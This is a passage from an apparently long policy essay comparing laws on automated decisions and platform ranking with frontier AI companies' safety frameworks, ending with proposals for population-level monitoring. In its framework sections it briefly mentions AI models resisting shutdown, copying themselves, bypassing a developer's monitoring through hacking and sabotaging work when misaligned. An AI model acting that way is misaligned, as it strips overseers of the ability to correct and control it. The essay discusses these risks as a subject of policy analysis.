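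California's rules on automated decisions also take effect on 1 January 2027, but they apply only when software replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that a business can avoid them by involving a person who knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. The rules also apply only to businesses above a certain size, such as those that process the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households a year.

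Suppose a loan officer sees a low score, reads the whole file and refuses the loan, but would have refused it without the score too. Colorado's 2024 test would probably have covered this case, because the score could have altered the decision. Its new test probably wouldn't, because the score didn't change the outcome. Now suppose the score changed the officer's mind. Colorado's new test would apply, but California's still wouldn't if the officer met the three conditions. The technology trade group CCIA (2026) objects that Colorado's threshold is much lower than California's and wants the state to tighten it.

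It is hard to know what an officer would have done without a score. The interim draft rules of October 2026 from Colorado's attorney general deal with this by presuming that an output influenced a decision if it concerned the individual, the decision-maker reviewed it and it was consistent with the outcome. The company using the software could rebut this presumption, for example by showing that the decision-maker independently reviewed substantial information. The law firm Fisher Phillips, writing about an earlier draft, said the presumption would apply to a recruiter who looks at a ranked list and hires from the top.

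In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that the presumption confuses correlation with causation. A trained reviewer who independently reaches the same conclusion as the software would trigger the presumption, and this would happen more often with more accurate software.

The Dane County results support this objection. A similar presumption would have covered about three-quarters of the cases in which the judge saw the recommendation, although showing it to judges raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points. The presumption can also miss real influence, as when a landlord rejects a recommended rent but still charges more because of it.

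Even so, there is a good case for putting the burden of proof on the company. Applicants can't see how a decision was made, whereas the company has the records and could measure the score's effect by randomly withholding it in some cases. If such tests counted as evidence, companies would have a reason to run them.

The new Colorado law is weaker on harms that appear only across many cases. Scace notes that the 2024 law required users of AI systems to take steps to prevent algorithmic discrimination, while the new one focuses mainly on notice and consumers' rights. After an unfavourable decision, the company must describe the software's role within 30 days, even if no one asks. The person can also request human review where this is commercially reasonable, and can ask the company to correct factual errors in their data but can't demand that it correct a score.

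These rights would have done little to correct the bias in the health score that predicted cost, because every patient's record could have been accurate and the bias could be seen only by comparing many patients.

### Mobley v. Workday

American discrimination law provides another way to challenge a score, because a claim can be based on results across a whole group of people. Workday sells software that many employers use to receive, screen and rank job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's system and got none of them. He sued Workday in 2023, alleging that its software discriminated by race, age and disability.

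Workday argued that its customers, not Workday, made the hiring decisions. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin, of the federal court in San Francisco, allowed the main discrimination claims to proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. Federal discrimination laws treat an employer's agents as employers. Mobley alleged that employers had handed Workday a traditional part of their job, rejecting some applicants and advancing others. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied, which suggested that no person had read the application.

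Lin distinguished this from a spreadsheet or an email program, which an employer might also use in hiring but which doesn't recommend anyone. It didn't matter that software did the work rather than a person, and Lin warned that treating the two differently could seriously weaken discrimination law. The court rejected a separate argument that Workday was an employment agency, because Mobley had not alleged that the company found workers for employers.

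As in SCHUFA, the supplier said that its customers made the decisions, and the court looked at what the supplier's software contributed. But the CJEU interpreted a rule about solely automated decisions, while Lin decided only that Mobley's allegations, if true, could make Workday liable.

In May 2025 Lin allowed the age claim to proceed as a nationwide collective action, which lets other applicants aged 40 and over join. Workday had objected that applicants had different qualifications and that employers used its tools differently. Lin held that the applicants shared a central question, whether Workday's recommendation system disadvantaged older applicants. Workday said in court papers that employers had used its software to reject 1.1 billion applications during the period. In July 2025 Lin extended the collective action to applicants whom employers had assessed with HiredScore, a product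 Workday had bought. Lin did not decide in either ruling whether the software discriminates.

The collective action fits the problem of shared scores better than rules about single decisions do. If ten employers use the same biased software, each might reject too few older applicants for anyone to notice, but a case against the supplier can combine their records. Discrimination law would still not help applicants who were repeatedly rejected because of the same score for reasons unrelated to age, race or another protected characteristic.

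### The Digital Services Act

The strictest rules in the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) depend instead on reach. They apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. These companies must assess every year whether their services create "systemic risks", including risks to elections, public debate, fundamental rights, public health and children. They must consider how their recommender systems contribute and take reasonable steps to reduce the risks. Independent auditors check their compliance, and the European Commission can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover.

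None of these duties depends on how autonomous the software is. A large platform would have to assess its ranking even if employees approved every change to the weights. The table compares the main tests and omits each law's narrower exemptions.

| Law | Credit score with automatic refusal | Credit score read by an officer | Very large social media feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Covered | Covered if the lender draws strongly on it | Rarely covered |
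| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Covered | Covered | Only if intended to influence voting |
| Colorado's 2026 law | Covered | Covered if it affects the outcome | Not covered |
| California's rules | Covered | Not covered if the officer meets three conditions | Not covered |
| DSA, systemic risks | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |

The last row shows that the DSA's idea of reach is also limited. SCHUFA holds data on about 68 million people, enough to pass a threshold of 45 million, but it isn't an online platform or a search engine.

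The DSA also gives users some control by requiring very large platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender system that doesn't use profiling. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to make this option easier to reach on Facebook and Instagram and to stop the apps from switching back to the profiled feed. The digital rights group Bits of Freedom had brought the case shortly before a Dutch election.

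In *Beyond possessive agency*, Mbioh (2025) criticises the GDPR, the DSA and the AI Act for treating users as people with settled intentions and platforms as separate tools, although recommender systems help to form those intentions. Mbioh goes too far in suggesting that the difference between what these systems predict and what users do is now negligible, because most predictions of clicks and replies are far less certain than that. But the X experiment supports a narrower version of the criticism. People who switched off the ranked feed kept following the accounts they had found through it, so a right to switch may come too late to undo some of the ranking's effects.

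### Enforcement and the risk assessments

In December 2025 the Commission issued its first fine under the DSA, charging X €120 million over its paid "verified" badges, its advertising database and its restrictions on researchers' access to data. The fine didn't concern ranking. In January 2026 the Commission extended a separate investigation of X to cover its recommender system, including the switch to one based on Grok.

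The case against TikTok deals with design more directly. In February 2026 the Commission reached the preliminary view that TikTok had broken the DSA through infinite scrolling, autoplay, push notifications and its highly personalised recommender system. It said TikTok had not adequately assessed how these features might harm users' well-being, and had ignored signs of compulsive use such as the time children spent on the app at night. Possible remedies included changes to the recommender system and effective screen-time breaks. TikTok rejected the findings.

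The Commission is concerned about night-time use, which it can measure, but a remedy would still need testing. The Chinese video app's bedtime reminders increased late-night viewing. A screen-time break works differently from a recommended video, but that result is a good reason not to assume that a well-meant change will work as intended.

The platforms published their first risk assessments in late 2024. These reports typically listed risks, rated their likelihood and severity, and described the company's safeguards. In March 2025 a coalition of civil society groups complained that the reports focused on users' content and contained too little about risks from platform design and too little data for outsiders to judge whether the safeguards worked.

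A count of removed posts doesn't show whether a ranking has changed what people believe or what publishers write. Long-running or regional experiments could show more, but the DSA doesn't require them or any single measure of influence, such as performative power.

Outside researchers face practical obstacles. Ruan, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ARTAI*, argue that auditing code is increasingly impractical because deep-learning systems are complex and change constantly. Researchers can also collect data from volunteers or set up test accounts, but these methods are hard to scale.

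Ruan and colleagues propose a simulation instead. Their prototype creates artificial users, connects them to a recommender system and classifies what the recommender shows them over time. An auditor could create two groups with the same interests but slightly different viewing histories, then check whether one group receives much more harmful content. This could reveal a problem before the system reaches the public, which suits a law meant to anticipate risks. But the simulation relies on assumptions about how users choose, for example that they usually pick items near the top. It can therefore show what a system might recommend to such users, but not how real people's opinions or health would change.

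Since October 2025, approved researchers have also been able to request platforms' internal data under the DSA. This data could help with the questions that simulations can't answer, especially if it includes the results of companies' own experiments.

### Nominal review and vague risks

The main weakness of decision-based laws is that a company can add a person to the process without giving that person much influence. In the earlier example, a recruiter received 2,400 applications and never opened the 1,000 that the software had not recommended. Under California's rules, the software would probably have replaced the recruiter's judgement in those cases. But the recruiter could glance at each of the 1,000 for ten seconds in less than three hours, and the employer might then say that a person had made every decision.

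Both states have tried to prevent this. California requires the reviewer to analyse relevant information, and Colorado requires anyone conducting a "meaningful human review" to consider the available primary evidence and not to default to the software's output. These are good conditions, but they are hard to enforce because a regulator can check whether the reviewer had training and authority more easily than whether the reviewer thought about the case. Automation bias makes enforcement even harder, since a reviewer may rely too much on a score while sincerely believing they made up their own mind.

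Stricter conditions also give companies less reason to pay for careful review if the same obligations apply however carefully people review a score. Crenshaw makes this argument against Colorado's presumption. The concern is reasonable, though careful review has benefits that don't depend on the law, such as catching mistakes.

Laws based on reach cover influence that no individual decision would reveal, but it is unclear how much influence is too much. The DSA refers to negative effects on civic discourse and electoral processes without specifying how to measure them. If a feed made people half a percentage point more likely to support one party, the company might consider the effect negligible, while a regulator might consider it a serious risk to a close election. Vague duties give regulators a lot of discretion, which matters more when the subject is political speech.

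A platform that fears a large fine may also show fewer lawful but controversial posts. In July 2025 a report by the Republican majority on the US House Judiciary Committee called the DSA a threat to free speech, including Americans' speech. The Commission denies that the law requires censorship, and the DSA requires platforms to consider freedom of expression when they assess and reduce risks. How well this protects lawful speech depends on the remedy. Ending autoplay affects all videos equally, but pushing down "hostile" political posts requires a person or a language model to decide which posts are hostile.

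In the United States, the First Amendment limits what a similar law could do. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that platforms engage in protected expression when they apply their own content standards to select and order posts in a feed. The Court left open whether the same protection extends to algorithms that respond only to users' behaviour. Rules about engagement ranking might therefore be more likely to survive a court challenge than rules about which views a platform promotes.

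The threshold of 45 million users is also a crude measure of influence. A social network used by everyone in Portugal would have fewer than 11 million EU users, so the DSA's systemic-risk rules would not apply to it. Yet it could affect a Portuguese election more than a platform with 45 million users spread across 27 countries.

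## What frontier AI safety frameworks measure

The companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models publish rules for themselves, called frontier safety frameworks. Each framework lists capabilities the company considers dangerous and what the company will do when a model reaches them. The frameworks apply to the models behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, so they don't cover ordinary feed rankers or hiring scores. But the two kinds of system are starting to overlap. X's language model Grok can label posts for the feed, employers use language models to screen applicants, and millions of people ask chatbots for advice.

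### What triggers safeguards

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. In each area, a model that crosses the "High" threshold needs extra safeguards, and one that crosses the "Critical" threshold needs them even during development.

A model reaches the High threshold for biology and chemistry if it can give someone with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known threat. It could do this just by answering questions. The Critical thresholds depend more on autonomy. For example, a model can reach the one for cybersecurity by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human intervention.

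OpenAI used to track "model autonomy" as a separate category. In 2025 it kept the part about AI research but moved a model's ability to act alone for long periods, and its ability to copy itself while resisting shutdown, to a list of topics for further study. It said its account of how these abilities would cause severe harm was not yet mature enough. In August 2026, after early evidence that an upcoming model might have reached the Critical cybersecurity threshold, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the framework.

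Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four "capability or usage" thresholds. The first covers help with known chemical and biological weapons, and the second covers help with new ones. The third covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have both extensive access to sensitive assets and at least a moderate capacity to pursue goals autonomously and by stealth. The fourth applies if a model could replace Anthropic's whole research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI doubles the pace of AI progress. For each threshold, Anthropic lists its own plans separately from its industry-wide recommendations, which it does not promise to follow alone.

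Google DeepMind builds its framework around "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without further safeguards. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, from April 2026, covers two broad types of risk. One is misuse, which includes cyberattacks, manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The other is automated AI research and misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026) reported in September that Google had tightened security for three types of capability.

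The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) gives companies a voluntary way to show that they meet the AI Act's duties for the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a threshold that measures neither autonomy nor reach. Companies that sign the code must assess four risks: CBRN weapons, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation. They set their own risk tiers, normally based on the model's capabilities.

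| Framework | Triggers that involve autonomy | Triggers that do not require it | Persuasion or manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | Automated AI research, some cyberattacks | Help with biological and chemical weapons | Removed in 2025 |
| Anthropic | Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, automated research | Help with chemical and biological weapons | No threshold |
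| Google DeepMind | Automated AI research and misalignment | CBRN weapons, some cyberattacks | Threshold since 2025 |
| EU code | Loss of control, some cyberattacks | CBRN weapons, some cyberattacks | One of the four risks |

These frameworks measure more than autonomy. A chatbot that explained how to make a nerve agent could cross several of the thresholds without taking any action itself. Most of the thresholds describe what a single model could do, or help someone do, in the worst case.

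### Why persuasion came and went

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, CBRN threats and model autonomy. The company dropped persuasion in April 2025, when its recent models had already reached the "medium" level, as Axios pointed out in *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that some critics singled out this change.

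OpenAI gave two reasons for excluding persuasion from its framework. It believed that many problems with AI persuasion needed solutions "at a systemic or societal level", and it said persuasion did not meet the framework's criteria. To qualify, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do with 2021 tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI did not say which criteria persuasion failed, but a gradual change in public opinion would have trouble meeting at least two, because its effects are not immediate and have no obvious equivalent in deaths or dollars.

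In May 2026, OpenAI added manipulation back in a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), which it published to meet new legal requirements in California and the EU. The risks it covers include influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns. The framework has three tiers each for cyberattacks, CBRN weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and thinks that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it.

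The same OpenAI document defines systemic risk as including a model's contribution to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in losses, from a single incident. If a frontier model recommended rents and cost 1.2 million tenants $70 a month each, the average that White House economists estimated for pricing algorithms, they would lose just over $1 billion in a year without any single incident. The definition doesn't exclude other severe harms, but its one numerical test wouldn't cover these losses.

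Google DeepMind, by contrast, added manipulation to its framework. The summary of the first version (Google DeepMind, 2024) lists autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced a new threshold for models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes contexts, causing harm at severe scale. They said the threshold put into practice the company's research on how generative AI manipulates people. A company representative said its new tests included human participants (Axios, *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025).

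This threshold takes scale into account, but Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* classes manipulation as misuse. A chatbot that nudged its users in one direction because of an accident of training would not easily fit that category.

Anthropic has never had a threshold for persuasion. In a footnote to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company recognised the potential risk but considered the capability "not yet sufficiently understood". In the 2026 version, it explains more generally that it keeps the policy's scope narrow to stay focused on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most. It deals with other concerns through its usage policy and research on societal impacts.

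The EU code comes closest to addressing aggregate influence. Its definition of harmful manipulation covers the strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs by targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. But the words "strategic" and "targeting" suggest that the distortion is deliberate.

### Chatbots that only answer questions

Anthropic's reason from 2025 is now weaker, because researchers have since measured chatbot persuasion in large experiments. For *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 people in the United Kingdom discuss political issues with 19 language models. The average condition moved people's views by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale, and a setup designed to be as persuasive as possible moved them by 15.9. Training a model for persuasion increased its effect by up to 51%, and instructions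 on how to persuade increased it by up to 27%. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than a point.

The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. In one experiment, 36% to 42% of the persuasive effect remained after a month.

Some experiments conducted before real elections have found smaller effects. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of chatbots on more than 2,300 Americans before the 2024 presidential election. A chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, while one arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In similar experiments before elections in Canada and Poland, opposing voters shifted by about 10 points.

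These chatbots had instructions to persuade, and the participants had agreed to talk to them. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2025) came closer to the situation of someone who asks a chatbot to explain a tax proposal. They gave 299 Democrats and Republicans a chatbot with a liberal lean, a conservative lean or neither, and asked them to form opinions on unfamiliar policies and divide up a city's budget. People moved towards the chatbot's lean even when it conflicted with their own party. The sample was small and the researchers had created the lean deliberately, so the experiment doesn't show how far ordinary chatbots lean.

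OpenAI said in October 2025 that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users. The 9.4-point effect doesn't apply to all of them, because most conversations have nothing to do with politics and the ordinary model isn't set up to change anyone's vote. The real effect per person may be close to zero.

A test of capability can miss a large total effect when the effect on each user is small. In a hypothetical case, model A has 10,000 users and changes the vote of one in ten, for a total of 1,000 votes. Model B has 100 million users and changes the vote of one in 200, always in the same direction, for a total of 500,000 votes. A test with 1,000 people in each group would easily detect A's effect and usually miss B's.

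Such tests also measure the wrong kind of behaviour for estimating a chatbot's influence on the public. OpenAI tries to find the most a determined attacker could get out of a model, including with its refusals removed. This makes sense for weapons, where one success could be catastrophic, but estimating influence requires knowing how the model behaves by default.

A larger audience does not clearly trigger a new assessment either. OpenAI's examples of releases that need testing include new frontier models, more capable agents and significant changes in how people can use an existing model, but not growth in the number of users. If a chatbot grew from one million to 500 million users with no new features, its capabilities would be the same and the original assessment would presumably still apply.

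None of these experiments shows whether a popular chatbot moves its users in the same direction, because the researchers assigned each chatbot a direction in advance. There are reasons to expect some correlation, since millions of people consult the same model, and language models from different companies often chose the same wrong answer in the study by Kim and colleagues. But a model that adopts each user's views could reinforce opposite opinions in different people and leave the average unchanged.

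### Gradual disempowerment

Some researchers think the accumulated effect of such systems could eventually be catastrophic. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that humanity could lose control of its future without any AI system seizing power. They start from the claim that economies, cultures and states have served human interests partly because they needed people. Firms need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas need people to spread them.

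If AI can do more of this work, competition will push institutions to rely on it. A firm that keeps people in a role AI does better will lose business, and a government that does so may fall behind its rivals. People then have less bargaining power. Kulveit and colleagues add that these losses can reinforce each other. For example, companies that no longer depend on workers can use their wealth to influence laws, and those laws can speed up automation, without anyone having to choose the final outcome.

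People with reliable AI assistants could ask them to watch for this and help prevent it. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that this would be enough, because an assistant that serves its owner perfectly doesn't remove the pressure to compete. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, that pressure led both firms to adopt an algorithm that made their hiring worse. Still, societies have often dealt with such problems through laws and treaties, and good AI advice might make agreement easier.

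People also probably would not lose power as soon as the economy stopped needing their work. Pensioners in democracies have considerable political influence, and shareholders control companies in which they do no work. Their power depends on institutions continuing to enforce their rights. Kulveit and colleagues fear that this enforcement would erode, but their evidence is mostly historical and theoretical.

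Other critics dispute how fast the change would happen. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI would spread through the economy over decades, and that much human work would shift to directing and supervising it. A slow transition would give institutions more time to adapt, but it would not by itself stop the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

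The gradual disempowerment argument only partly applies to rankers and scores. It is mainly about institutions that no longer need people to write, vote and hire, while rankers and scores influence people who still do. The closest parallel is the Polish party whose posts were still written by people, but which said it had made them more negative to suit Facebook's ranking. This falls far short of a permanent loss of human control, and no experiment has tested the steps that would lead from one to the other.

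Such a process would be difficult to detect using these frameworks. Anthropic's threshold for automated research mentions disruptions to the global balance of power, but only "rapid" ones. Its threshold for misaligned AI is unusual in including how much people rely on a system, but Anthropic's concern there is that heavy reliance would give a misaligned model opportunities for sabotage. A model that does not aim to sabotage anything could change millions of decisions without meeting that threshold.

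### Four systems compared

The table compares a feed ranker, a hiring score, an advice chatbot and an autonomous coding agent, which writes and runs software with little supervision. "Correlation" means the degree to which a system moves people in the same direction or makes the same mistake about them. E marks entries based on measurements, and J marks judgements.

| | Feed ranker | Hiring score | Advice chatbot | Coding agent |
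|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Low over what people read, high over the order (J) | Low if a recruiter reads the file, high if rejection is automatic (J) | Low (J) | High (J) |
| Reach | Hundreds of millions (E) | Millions of applications (E) | Hundreds of millions (E) | Usually one person or company per task (J) |
| Effect per person | Small or undetected on opinions (E) | Large if it costs someone a job, but how often is unknown (J) | Several points when told to persuade (E), probably much less otherwise (J) | Usually small, occasionally severe (J) |
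| Correlation | One direction on X, no shift detected on Facebook (E) | High, though partly for reasons other than the software (E) | Possibly high (J) | Possibly high for shared coding errors (J) |
| Reversibility | Weights are easy to change, but followed accounts remain (E) | Score is easy to change, but lost jobs are hard to restore (J) | Over a third of a persuasive effect lasted a month (E) | Code is often recoverable, but leaked data is not (J) |

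The hiring figure comes from pymetrics, whose software handled about 4.2 million applications. Some people applied more than once, so the number of people affected is lower. The evidence on whether chatbots' influence is reversible comes from models set up to persuade, and the effects of ordinary advice might fade faster or slower.

The coding agent ranks first by autonomy and last by reach. Adding the rows together into one score would hide this difference, as well as the different reasons why correlation matters. Correlation can change the average opinion in a feed, while in hiring it concentrates rejections on the same people.

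Every entry for the coding agent is a judgement. Companies extensively test what these agents can do, but those tests don't measure the agents' total effect on a population. One agent normally affects few people, but a flaw it introduced into widely used software could affect as many people as a feed does.

### The case for keeping autonomy central

Loss of control is the best reason to give autonomy special treatment, because most other safeguards assume that people can still correct the system. OpenAI warns that a model with strong hacking skills and long-range autonomy could bypass the company's monitoring and so undermine its ability to limit every other risk. Feed rankers do not pose this threat; X's ranker, for example, had no way to prevent people at the company from reducing the weight of a reply.

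This justifies strict thresholds for autonomy, but it doesn't justify ignoring other kinds of influence. A company can assess how many people a chatbot sways without relaxing its tests for sabotage.

Speed is another reason. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity during training. In the most serious cases, it expects staff to pause the work unless they can confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false. Feeds change opinions over weeks, if at all, which leaves more time to respond. But the extra time helps only if someone is measuring the effect and is willing to act on it. Facebook heard complaints from political parties about its 2018 ranking formula but took until 2020 to remove part of the boost for civic posts.

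That delay also makes switching a ranker off a weaker safeguard. Operators can do it, which is a real advantage over a model that resists shutdown, but they may not want to lose engagement. And when X's ranked feed was switched off, users still followed the accounts they had found through it.

The EU's Digital Services Act already requires the largest platforms to assess their recommender systems, so it would be wasteful for AI companies' frameworks to duplicate that work for feeds in Europe. This argument is weaker for countries with no similar law and for chatbots, which the Act's systemic-risk rules cover only if they count as very large online platforms or search engines.

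Finally, a framework that covers every risk may handle all of them poorly. A company has a limited number of experts, and its main sanction is to hold back a model until safeguards are ready. That sanction suits a model that could help build a biological weapon, but it is harder to apply to a half-point shift in opinion that becomes visible only after release. A threshold for influence would also require companies to decide which changes of opinion are harmful, a political judgement they are poorly placed to make.

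The need for focus doesn't mean that the omitted risks are minor. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks over a five-year horizon. The five risks they expected to be most severe were false information, the centralisation of power, dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, and weapons and cyberattacks. Saeri and colleagues caution that the ratings summarise beliefs and are not calibrated forecasts. Dangerous capabilities also include persuasion, so the survey doesn't measure how worried the experts were about persuasion alone. The ratings do suggest that many of the experts would not treat social and political harms as secondary. The need for focus is therefore a better reason to assess these harms separately than to leave them out.

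### Possible changes

Population-level monitoring would measure a system's effects after release. An operator could give randomly chosen groups different versions of a chatbot, then survey them on subjects they had discussed with it. The groups would have to be very large to reveal a half-point shift, but a popular chatbot has enough users. The operator could also ask the model the same questions every month and check whether its answers had begun to lean one way. Kulveit and colleagues also recommend tracking how far institutions depend on AI.

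Existing monitoring is aimed at misuse. OpenAI favours post-release monitoring for manipulation, but its example is influence operations, in which somebody misuses the model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on post-launch monitoring and account enforcement, but suspending an abusive account does not correct a lean that affects every user. Monitoring for such a lean would be more intrusive because the operator would have to learn about people's opinions, so it would need informed consent and outside scrutiny.

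Staged release would make a new version available to 1% of users, then 10%, then everyone, with a check at each step. It is inexpensive, and software companies already use it to catch faults. It works best for detecting harms that appear quickly in individual users. It would miss much of the influence that depends on scale, such as changes in what people publish. Releasing a version to whole regions would reveal more of these effects but would expose more people at once.

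A separate societal-impact threshold could trigger a review when a system reached a certain number of users or when many institutions came to depend on it. The EU's AI Act already provides a basis for this by letting the Commission consider the number of registered users when it decides whether a model below the computing threshold poses systemic risk. The Act also presumes that a model has wide reach once 10,000 businesses in the EU have access to it. Anthropic's "usage" threshold is another precedent, although it has a different purpose.

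Reaching the threshold should trigger measurement, not an automatic ban, since a popular system may have no harmful effect. If the review found a consistent lean, the operator could correct it, publish the results or let outside researchers repeat the test. For a hiring score, it would be more useful to check how often every employer that uses it rejects the same applicants.

Of these changes, staged release is the easiest to adopt, but it would reveal the least about aggregate influence. A usage threshold combined with randomised monitoring would address that influence more directly and leave the limits on autonomous systems as they are. The company teams that already study societal impacts could run it, so it need not take time from the people who test for weapons and sabotage. The main difficulty is that the operator would be measuring its own influence and could choose questions unlikely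 to reveal any. An outside body would therefore need to choose at least some of the questions and see the results before the company decided what to publish.
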